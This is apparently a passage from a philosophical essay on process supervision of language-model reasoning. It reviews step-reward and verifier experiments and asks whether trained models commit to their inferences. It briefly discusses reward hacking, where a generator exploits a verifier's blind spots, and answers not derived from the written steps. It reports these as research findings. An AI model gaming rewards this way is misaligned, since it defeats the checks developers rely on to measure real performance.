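The verdict can also appear in the text that the model reads, as a comment such as "step 3 doesn't follow". The model could then use the comment as an extra premise in what it writes next, or as a prompt to work out the step again. Only this use of the verdict resembles testimony, since a reward or a choice among solutions gives the model no statement about the step.

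A formal checker such as Lean can supply the verdict on each step, which changes what the verdict is based on. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts process reward models, which predict whether a step is correct, with programs that check it. In its method, each operation declares the kinds of input it takes and the kind of output it gives, and a program checks every step against those declarations. This requires no human labels, but a step can have the right kinds of input and output and still be the wrong step to take. Lean also checks whether each step follows logically.

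*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean's verdicts both to reward a model in training and to help it correct its proofs afterwards. Each problem gives some facts, some rules and a statement that is true, false or undetermined. The model writes one argument that the statement is true, one that it is false and one that it is undetermined. The first two include proofs in Lean's language, and Lean's verdict on each proof affects only that argument's reward. When Lean rejects a proof by the trained model, the model reads the error message and tries again.

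### The first experiments

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They used reward models both to train the generator, the model that writes the solutions, and to choose among its finished solutions. According to He (2022), their best results reduced the rate of wrong final answers from 16.8% to about 13%, and the rate at which human annotators found mistakes in the reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%. Feedback on answers alone was enough for the first improvement and needed fewer labels. Uesato and colleagues found that feedback on steps, or something that approximated it, helped to get the reasoning right as well.

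In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people judge the steps of a generator's solutions, which produced the PRM800K labels. They trained a reward model to predict those judgments and used it to rank new solutions, but they didn't train the generator on the verdicts. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over outcome supervision at about 8%.

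Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller, better controlled comparison, in which a large process reward model replaced the human judges and labelled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem. They trained three series of smaller reward models on the same solutions. The first learned from the large model's verdicts on each step, the second from its verdicts on whole solutions, and the third from whether the final answer matched the answer key. The models trained on step verdicts did best at every dataset size. Those trained on whole-solution verdicts also did better than those trained on the answer key, under which solutions that reach the right answer by luck count as correct.

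Verdicts on steps produced a better judge of solutions, but this experiment couldn't show that they produce a better reasoner. OpenAI's *improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* also left open how far the results would extend beyond mathematics. Later in 2023, Wang and colleagues did train generators with step-by-step rewards from their automatic labels. The better of two small models then solved 84.1% of GSM8K problems and 33.0% of the harder MATH set.

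### Training generators on step verdicts

Outcome supervision remains the more common way to train generators. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), most reinforcement learning for reasoning tasks relies on outcome rewards alone. A program can compare answers with a key using very little compute, and a generator can't easily game this check. According to the same paper, step rewards can make training less stable and chains of thought needlessly long.

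In some deductive tasks, step rewards haven't helped. Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, trained three small models on puzzles that require a long chain of deductions. In one set, a model must work out the price of a dish from statements comparing it with other dishes. Half of these puzzles lack a statement needed for the solution, so their correct answer is "Unknown". When they rewarded only correct answers, all three models ended up answering "Unknown" every time and scored 50%.

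Liu and colleagues got no useful signal from step rewards in any of the three models, on either the price puzzles or a set of logic puzzles. Step rewards ought to be useful here, because a solution that fails at the ninth step may contain eight good ones. The researchers tried many designs, splitting the text into steps by sentences, lines or explicit tags. To score the steps, they used another model, a comparison of intermediate prices with the correct ones, or measures of the model's own uncertainty. They publish no figures for these attempts, so it is hard to tell how close any of them came to working.

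Adding a complete correct derivation to each group of solutions worked much better. One model made the largest gain, from 50% to 99.3% on the price puzzles. The other two reached only 65.7% and 60.6%. A derivation shows the model what to write, whereas a verdict can only change how likely the model is to repeat what it already writes.

*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) reports the opposite for its deductive tasks. The experiment varied the weight on step rewards upwards from 0, where only the answer counts. Deduction improved most at a weight of 0.8. In abductive tasks, which ask for an explanation of given facts, training on answers alone made the model worse than it was before training, and a weight of 0.2 was enough to fix this. The tasks and rewards differed from those of Liu and colleagues, who found that any plausible step reward was specific to one kind of task. Step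 rewards may help when someone has found a good way to judge the steps of the particular task, and finding one may often be the hard part.

Even when step verdicts are accurate, a generator that gets a bonus for each good step may learn to write fluent solutions that end in the wrong answer. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes taking the wrong solutions to each problem and subtracting their average step score from each one's score. If three wrong solutions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their bonuses become +0.3, 0 and −0.3. This preserves the ranking among the wrong solutions but gives them no bonus on average.

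Rahman and colleagues report a clearer success. A small model averaged 34.5% on six mathematics benchmarks before reinforcement learning and 43.9% after training with an answer key. When the reward came instead from a process reward model, with no answer key, the small model reached 47.4% if the reward model explained its verdict on each step and 44.1% if it gave verdicts without explanations. But the reward in these runs was the reward model's final verdict on the whole solution, which it reached by checking the steps. The small model got no separate reward for any step.

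### Step-checking that nobody rewarded

A verifier can also learn to judge steps from verdicts on answers. Fan and colleagues gave a model a problem and a finished solution. The model wrote out its thoughts, labelled each step as right or wrong, and then predicted whether the solution was correct. It got a reward of 1 if that last prediction was right and 0 if it wasn't, so its step labels had no effect on the reward. After training on only 3,200 solutions, its score on ProcessBench had risen from 60.3 to 85.2. (This was a verifier, so the result doesn't show that generators learn to check their own steps in the same way.)

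The likely reason is that checking the steps is a good way to find out whether the answer is right. A version that gave its labels without writing any thoughts first improved by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 for the same model when it wrote them. Fan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on what the thoughts must contain:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information, in bits, that the thoughts Z carry about Y beyond what was already in R. Y is the correct labels for the steps, and R is the model's internal state before it started writing. D is whether the solution is correct, and H(D | R) is the uncertainty about D given R. P_e is how often the model's prediction is wrong, and H_b converts this error rate into bits. The last term is the uncertainty about D that remains once the step labels are known.

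If R leaves the chances at 50–50, there is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the model's predictions are wrong 10% of the time, H_b is about 0.47. If the step labels also determine whether the solution is correct, the last term is 0, and the thoughts must carry at least 0.53 bits about the steps. However, the bound can never exceed 1 bit, because a solution is either correct or not. One bit is enough to tell whether there is a mistake, but identifying one step among ten equally likely ones takes about 3.3 bits. The theorem therefore doesn't explain how the model learned to locate mistakes, and the evidence that it did comes from the test scores.

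The effect can also disappear. One of the models Fan and colleagues trained kept getting better at predicting whether answers were right, while its ability to find wrong steps improved at first and then declined. They suggest it had found a shortcut. The gains were smaller for agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, because an agent can fail a task by leaving something out, even if no step it took was clearly wrong.

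### How often verifiers are wrong

The best verifiers still make many mistakes. Fan and colleagues report ProcessBench scores of 79.4 for GPT-5.4-Instruct, 79.3 for Claude-4.7-Opus, and 87.9 for the older o1-mini. The first two had no special training as verifiers. Chi and Wang gave several models 100 derivations of seven to ten steps each. GPT-5 classified 86.6% of the steps correctly but found the first invalid step in only 57.5% of the derivations. The corresponding figures for Gemini-3.1 were 94.1% and 82.5%.

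Chi and Wang conclude that finding the first error is more than ordinary step classification, but the gap in accuracy between the two tasks may simply reflect how many judgments the first one takes. To locate an error at the fifth step, a verifier has to pass four steps and then fail one, so it needs five correct judgments in a row. If each model's mistakes were independent, GPT-5 would manage this about 49% of the time and Gemini-3.1 about 74%, and both did better than that.

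The labels that verifiers learn from contain errors too. Rahman and colleagues had a model judge every step 16 times and took the majority verdict. When they labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's labels, they agreed with the majority verdict on 89% of the steps and with a single judgment on 76%.

Training can make such errors more harmful than these rates suggest. If a verifier regularly passes a certain kind of bad step, training makes such steps more common, and the verifier keeps passing them. Developers call it reward hacking when the generator learns to score well without doing what the scores should measure. *VeriGate* lists reward hacking among the weaknesses of process reward models, along with bias and poor calibration, and Rahman and colleagues encountered it in their training. A formal checker is much harder to exploit, as long as the formal statement means the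 same thing as the original problem.

### When the model reads the verdict

Chen and colleagues let their model read Lean's verdicts after training. When Lean rejects a proof, the model receives the error message and a description of what remains to be proved, and it can try up to three repairs. If none works, the system uses the model's answer even though it has no valid proof. The whole method, including training, improved on the best competing method by an average of 6.39% and 5.00% for two of the models and by 1.83% for a third.

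Lean's message always reports a failure, and it includes a list of unproved goals as well as a verdict. The list shows the model where to look for the mistake, so the message is partly an explanation. If the model repairs the proof, the new proof doesn't use Lean's message as a premise, just as the student's algebra didn't use the checker's remark as one.

The experiment doesn't test whether the model would accept a *false* verdict. Lean's verdicts on whether a formal proof is valid are correct, so the model is always right to accept them. A test of deference would have to give a model false verdicts on some of its valid steps and some of its invalid ones, and count how often it changes its assessment in each case.

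Rahman and colleagues found that true information can mislead a model that judges steps. They gave one group of verifiers the correct final answer to each problem, expecting this to help. Reward models trained on the resulting labels scored 66.4 on ProcessBench, slightly below the 67.5 of those trained on majority verdicts from verifiers that weren't given the answer. They attribute this to the verifiers relying too much on the answer, passing flawed steps when a solution ended with it and failing sound steps when it didn't, although the answer alone doesn't show which steps follow.

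## Whether a process-supervised model gains the commitment

Suppose developers reward a language model for each step that a verifier passes. The verifier repeatedly passes the step from "n² is even" to "n is even", and by the end of training the model writes that step whenever a problem calls for it. A person who made this inference would be answerable for the linking claim that if n² is even, then n is even. It is much less clear that the model is answerable for that claim, or that the verifier's verdicts could make it answerable.

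The five positions on what a checker can give the student also have consequences for the model. Their defenders wrote mainly about human reasoners, so the answers below apply their accounts to a new case.

### What each position requires of the model

For Fumerton and Leite, the model would need a justified belief that the evenness of n² supports the evenness of n. The student could get one from the checker's record, but the model never reads its rewards, so it has no record to argue from. When a user asks about the link, the model may still defend it very well by writing out the algebra. If this shows that the model has a justified belief, the justification comes from the algebra and not from the verifier's record.

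On the transmission view, a hearer can gain a speaker's justification only by accepting what the speaker says, and adjusting a model's weights doesn't tell it anything. The verifier may not have the right justification either, since a process reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels scores how promising a step is, not whether it is valid. The model is more likely to gain justification when it reads the verdict as a comment, especially one from Lean, but it would still have to draw the conclusion itself.

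Hlobil would ask whether the model takes its premise to support its conclusion. No verdict can do this for the model, but he allows that training can lead someone to do it. Rewards might therefore lead the model to take its premise as support, as months of ticks might lead the student to.

On Blake-Turner's view, a model's transition from one belief to another is an inference only if it commits the model to the link between the two beliefs, and whether it is an inference depends only on the transition's intrinsic nature. Suppose developers train one model with a verifier and copy its weights into another. Given the same problem, the two models make the same transitions, so either both commit themselves or neither does, even though no verifier judged the copy. The verifier's verdicts could therefore help produce a model that commits itself, but they couldn't constitute its commitment.

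The verdicts help most on views that require only a reliable disposition. Rewards can make a model's steps more reliable, which is what Goldman's account requires if the model starts from justified beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would also require a logical rule built into the system, and a habit of writing certain steps doesn't show that the model has one. But these are conditions for inferring or for being justified, not for being answerable. McHugh and Way come closest to a condition for answerability when they say that a reasoner, in a weak sense, *treats* her premises as supporting her conclusion. A trained model might do this if it has something like beliefs to use as premises.

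### Why a reward isn't a commitment

When a verifier passes a step, the verifier, or whoever is responsible for it, vouches for the inference. The reward then makes the model more likely to write similar steps. Training applies the same calculation whatever the text says, so rewarding an invalid step such as "n² is divisible by 4, so n is divisible by 4", or a line of gibberish, would make that more likely too. A reward for a sentence therefore can't by itself commit the model to what the sentence says. Similarly, an actor doesn't take on an obligation by being praised for how he makes a promise on stage.

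If the model isn't answerable for what it says, somebody else may be. *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022) assigns responsibility for a system's "commitments" to the organisation that deploys it, because the system can't suffer the consequences. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) reports a related condition from Butlin and Viebahn, who think something can make assertions only if those it interacts with can sanction it for breaking the norms of assertion. A student who fails an exam because she relied on a bad step that a model had marked as correct can complain to the company that runs it, but it is hard to see how she could sanction the model.

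The argument from rewards shows that a reward isn't enough for a commitment, but not that a model trained with rewards has none. Praise also makes a child more likely to repeat an argument, good or bad, yet children who learn this way grow up to draw conclusions for which they are answerable. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against a similar confusion of how a model was trained with what it does. Their "redescription fallacy" is to infer that a model can only predict the next token because its first stage of training rewarded nothing else.

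### Transitions that commit the model

One reply to the argument is therefore that training can produce a model whose own transitions commit it. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, provide some support for this, although they set aside whether models genuinely reason. They compare base models, which have only learned to predict text, with models further trained to follow instructions. A base model that reads a question and then the word "Answer" may continue with a wrong answer and an explanation of why it is wrong, as a textbook might. That isn't a failed attempt to answer the question, because the model was only continuing the text in a likely way. Further training rewards or demonstrates successful responses, and Chan and colleagues argue that correctness then becomes a fair standard for judging the model.

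Process supervision seems to extend this standard to each step. A model that reaches the right answer through an invalid step has done everything it was trained to do if developers reward only final answers, but not if they reward valid steps. But the standard depends on the labels. A model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels could be criticized at most for writing steps that are unlikely to lead to the right answer.

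Being subject to a standard isn't the same as having a commitment, either. A kitchen scale that reads 20 grams too high fails to meet the standard its makers set for it, but it has no commitment about how much the flour weighs. To support this reply, one would have to show that the model has something like beliefs in its premises, that these cause its conclusions, and that it responds appropriately when an inference turns out to be bad.

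### Commitments that others attribute

The other reply starts from Robert Brandom's account of language, on which commitments are social statuses that depend on how members of a practice treat one another. People in a conversation keep score of what each of them is committed to and entitled to claim. If someone says that n is even because n² is, her listeners will hold her to the claim that the second fact supports the first. On this view, a verifier's endorsement might help to *constitute* the model's commitment.

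In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) apply Brandom's account to language models. They discuss training in which people compare a model's responses and a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. They interpret negative feedback as a kind of sanction, through which people and the model together establish what the model ought to say. They add that models can evaluate and reinforce one another's outputs without a human present.

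Verdicts on steps seem to fit this interpretation better than preferences do, because a preference only ranks one whole response above another, while marking the fifth step wrong faults that step in particular. Marking a step wrong also fits better than marking it right. It makes sense to fault the model for a bad step only if one treats the model as having claimed it, whereas approving a step more naturally adds to what the model is entitled to claim.

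*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio 2026) uses Brandom to reach the opposite conclusion. People assess what a model writes, but the model doesn't keep score of anyone else's commitments. Fenoglio thinks that undertaking a commitment means having a place in a practice of reciprocal assessment, where others can challenge and sanction a participant and losing an entitlement has consequences for her. He calls this a positional criterion, not a behavioural one, so no performance by a model could show that the model meets it. He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a place.

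Correcting a model by changing its weights isn't necessarily sanctioning it, even if the change is more thorough than any criticism of a person. A piano tuner corrects a flat string by tightening it, but he isn't sanctioning the string. A student whose step is marked wrong can ask her checker to look at it again, whereas a model in training has no verdict in front of it to dispute. Its exchange with Lean after training is a little closer to what Fenoglio describes, since the model reads the rejection and tries again, but it can't challenge Lean in return. Two models that rewarded each other's steps would at least be assessing each other, though Fenoglio would presumably object that their verdicts still matter only because people use them.

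If attribution by others were enough for commitment, without reciprocity, a teacher who put a cross beside a parrot's "n is even" would make the parrot answerable for it. Arai and Tsugawa point out that Brandom distinguishes creatures that use concepts in reasoning from those that merely sense things, but they leave open what would put a language model in the first group. So the Brandom reply seems to fail for current process supervision, though it could succeed for a system that took part in giving and challenging reasons over time.

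The two replies are also hard to combine. On Blake-Turner's account, exact copies of a model make the same inferences wherever they run, but on Brandom's, one copy could have commitments that another lacks if people argue only with the first and hold it to what it says. Someone defending the claim that the model has the commitment has to choose between these accounts.

### Whether the written steps produce the answer

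A model infers its answer from the steps it has written only if those steps help produce the answer, and their appearing before the answer doesn't show that they do.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off chains of thought after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. Their "commitment boundary" is the sentence that brings the largest jump in the model's confidence. By "commitment" they mean that the answer has become fixed, not that anyone is answerable for it. In all three models they tested, the boundary usually came well before the end of the chain. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13–23% of the text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

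Scalena and colleagues then took gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition problems and changed some of the numbers by up to 5. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, 61% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed half of the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%. So the answer depends heavily on what comes before the boundary. The comparison is slightly biased towards this result, because the model could still read the intact earlier text when the later text was corrupted, but had nothing else to read when the earlier text was corrupted. They also kept only chains of thought that clearly improved the model's answer, so their figures don't show how often written steps matter in general.

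Much of the text after the boundary consists of hedging and rechecking, which Scalena and colleagues call "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. But a student who has proved that n is even may also try an example to make sure. If the example works, she keeps her answer, but it was still a real check if she would have changed her mind had it failed. Cutting off the text shows only that a check made no difference this time. When half of the later numbers were wrong, 28% of the answers changed, so that text can affect the answer.

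Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the importance of a step by having a small model complete the solution 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it. The step's *advantage* is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here s is the problem and everything written so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the chance that a completion from s reaches a particular answer, and Q(s, a) is that chance after a is added. If that answer is the correct one, the advantage is the change in Math-Shepherd's soft label from one step to the next.

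In one solution, the model twice wondered whether it had made an error. The two remarks look equally important, but the first didn't affect the chance of reaching the final answer, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%. Steps with a substantial effect were relatively rare. In wrong solutions, the statement of the final answer was the step that most often had a substantial effect. Du and colleagues take this to suggest that models not using their longer "thinking" mode often invent a wrong answer at the end. If so, the model didn't infer that answer from the earlier steps, however plausible they look.

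A low advantage is weaker evidence against inference than it seems. Suppose all 50 completions from just before a step include that step, and all 50 reach the right answer. V(s) and Q(s, a) are then both 1, and the advantage is 0, even if every completion would have failed without the step. The measure detects steps that the model might not have taken, and a well-trained model takes its routine steps almost every time. The same problem affects another result from Du and colleagues. When one small model used its thinking mode, the share of its responses that were likely to succeed from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. They conclude that the model had effectively solved more problems before it began to write. But each completion contains the rest of a chain of thought, so the model may instead have become more reliable at reasoning to the answer.

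*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) also reports that only a small subset of steps influences the answer. It calls the rest decorative, though it notes that its method is approximate and may miss some causal pathways. If decorative steps are common, that is a problem for process reward models, because they evaluate only the text. Du and colleagues found that models asked to pick out the important steps did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score. Training a model for the task helped a great deal with wrong solutions but much less with correct ones. A verifier may therefore reward a step that the answer doesn't depend on, though it can still be right that the step is valid.

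Experiments on training with bad steps raise another doubt. Millière and Buckner report evidence that the validity of a chain of thought can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is correct, and that models can even perform better after training on invalid or nonsensical chains. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) cites work by Stechly and colleagues to the same effect, for certain tasks. A correct answer after valid steps is therefore weak evidence that the model got the answer from those steps. But a model that learned from nonsense may work quite differently from one that learned from valid steps.

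A large effect on the answer wouldn't establish an inference, since one of the depressive's thoughts also reliably causes the other without an inference. The experiments can only rule inferences out. If no intervention on a premise ever affects the conclusion, the model didn't base its conclusion on that premise. The model might still be answerable for the link between them. A judge who decides a case on a hunch and then writes down her reasons didn't infer her decision from them, but other people can still hold her to them.

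### Whether language models infer at all

All of the positions except Brandom's assume a reasoner with beliefs or something like them, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have any. Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue that models don't think. In their view, thinkers must be mostly rational, but a model that thought would be irrational, because its premises would be about patterns in text, which don't support conclusions about the world. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager reply in *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) that bad inferences are still inferences, so an irrational model would be a thinker.

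Gottlieb and colleagues nevertheless suggest that models, if they think at all, probably associate rather than infer. Their test, which draws on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's, is whether giving reasons can change a transition directly. If it changes only through extinction (repeatedly presenting one item without the other) or counterconditioning (attaching an opposite value to it), it is probably associative. They classify further training on text as extinction, and training on people's ratings as counterconditioning because a low score discourages whatever produced the response. Step-by-step rewards would presumably count as counterconditioning too.

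But this describes how developers change the model, not the model that results. The student's ticks are also a kind of conditioning, and she may still drop a bad step as soon as she sees a counterexample. The important question is whether the trained model can respond to reasons, and the obvious way to test this is to give it reasons.

Gottlieb and colleagues deny that this would settle the matter. They point out that a model's weights don't change during a conversation. They think any beliefs the model has are in its weights, so it can't come to believe what a user tells it or be moved by that as a reason. The weakest step in their argument is the claim that the beliefs must be in the weights. A person who can't form new long-term memories can still follow an argument and change her mind before she forgets it. A model also has *activations*, temporary states that depend on the text it is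 reading. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that these activations represent the world and can be true or false. If some of them can also function as beliefs, a model could respond to a reason without any change to its weights.

It is uncertain whether any activations play that part. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. Millière and Buckner report that Cappelen and Dever are more confident, because they think that models literally answer questions and that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions. On the other hand, some *probes*, simple programs trained to detect from a model's activations whether it represents a statement as true, did worse than chance on the negations of the statements they had learned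 from. These probes had apparently picked up something other than truth, though the model might still have beliefs that they missed.

The evidence about rules is more direct. Gottlieb and colleagues cite studies suggesting that models don't use the structured, language-like representations that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require. Millière and Buckner describe a small model that learned to trace variables through computer programs, at first with shallow shortcuts and eventually with a general procedure that worked for any variables and values. They also report that language models can form a general mechanism for syllogisms, though conflicting knowledge about the world can override it. People are similarly more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion. Millière and Buckner conclude that models may be able to infer in principle, if not in practice, on accounts that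 don't require an appreciation of support, but they find the case tenuous on accounts like Boghossian's, which do.

Højer rejects the word "reasoning" for models altogether. He describes a language model as a function from a text to probabilities for what comes next, and argues that its logical-looking behaviour reflects regularities in its training data. He is right that nothing in the training guarantees logical consistency, but nothing guarantees it in people either. His description also leaves open how the model computes those probabilities, and it might use a general procedure like the one for tracing variables.

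### Three tests

It would help to know whether a model withdraws a conclusion when someone refutes the link supporting it. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses a view on which anyone who asserts something is committed to withdrawing it if it is shown to be untrue. The corresponding commitment for a link is to stop relying on it once someone shows that it doesn't hold, even if the conclusion happens to be true. Suppose that a model is given that n² is divisible by 4, and writes that n is therefore divisible by 4 and so even. A researcher points out that n could be 2. The model should withdraw the claim that n is divisible by 4, but if it finds another argument that n is even, it can keep that claim. A model that just apologises and withdraws both claims has responded to the objection without working out which claims it affects. The test should also include spurious objections, because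 otherwise a model that accepts every objection would pass.

If one counterexample stops the model from making the bad step for the rest of the conversation, that is some evidence against Gottlieb and colleagues. The model may well repeat the step in a new conversation, but this could be because the new conversation has no record of the correction.

A second test is whether the model applies the same link in new cases. Højer supplies a measure of this, which he calls inferential invariance. For a rule r, such as modus ponens, a model has it if

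κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

for every premise text x and conclusion y that the rule connects. Here κ(y | x) is the probability that the model continues x with y, and δ is a small allowance for error. The condition must also hold when someone rewords x without changing its logic. For the student's step, the new cases could replace "even" with divisibility by each number from 3 to 10, only some of which keep the step valid. A model that accepts all of them has learned too broad a habit. One that accepts only the valid ones has what the reliabilist wants, but Hlobil could still ask whether it takes the premise to support the conclusion.

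The third test is whether the model keeps a valid step when a verifier wrongly rejects it. A reliable verifier's rejection is a good reason to doubt a step, so the model needs a chance to rework the step before deciding. If, for example, it abandons 80% of the invalid steps that the verifier rejects and 80% of the valid ones, it is following the verdict. If it abandons 80% of the invalid steps but only 10% of the valid ones, it is responding largely to the steps themselves. If it also writes out the algebra in defence of the valid ones, Fumerton and Leite have better reason to credit it with a justified belief about the link.

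The tests would separate some positions better than others. Goldman's account requires only the second test. For Blake-Turner, all three would provide evidence of commitment without defining it. For Fenoglio, no score on these tests could show that a model is committed, because his criterion isn't about behaviour.

To find out what the *verdicts* contribute, researchers would also have to compare models that start from the same weights. One could be rewarded for valid steps, another only for correct answers, and a third for randomly chosen steps, while a fourth could receive no further training. If all four did equally well, the verdicts would have added nothing that these tests can detect. If only the first did well, the verdicts would have helped produce the behaviour expected of a committed reasoner, but Blake-Turner and Fenoglio would still disagree about whether the model is one.
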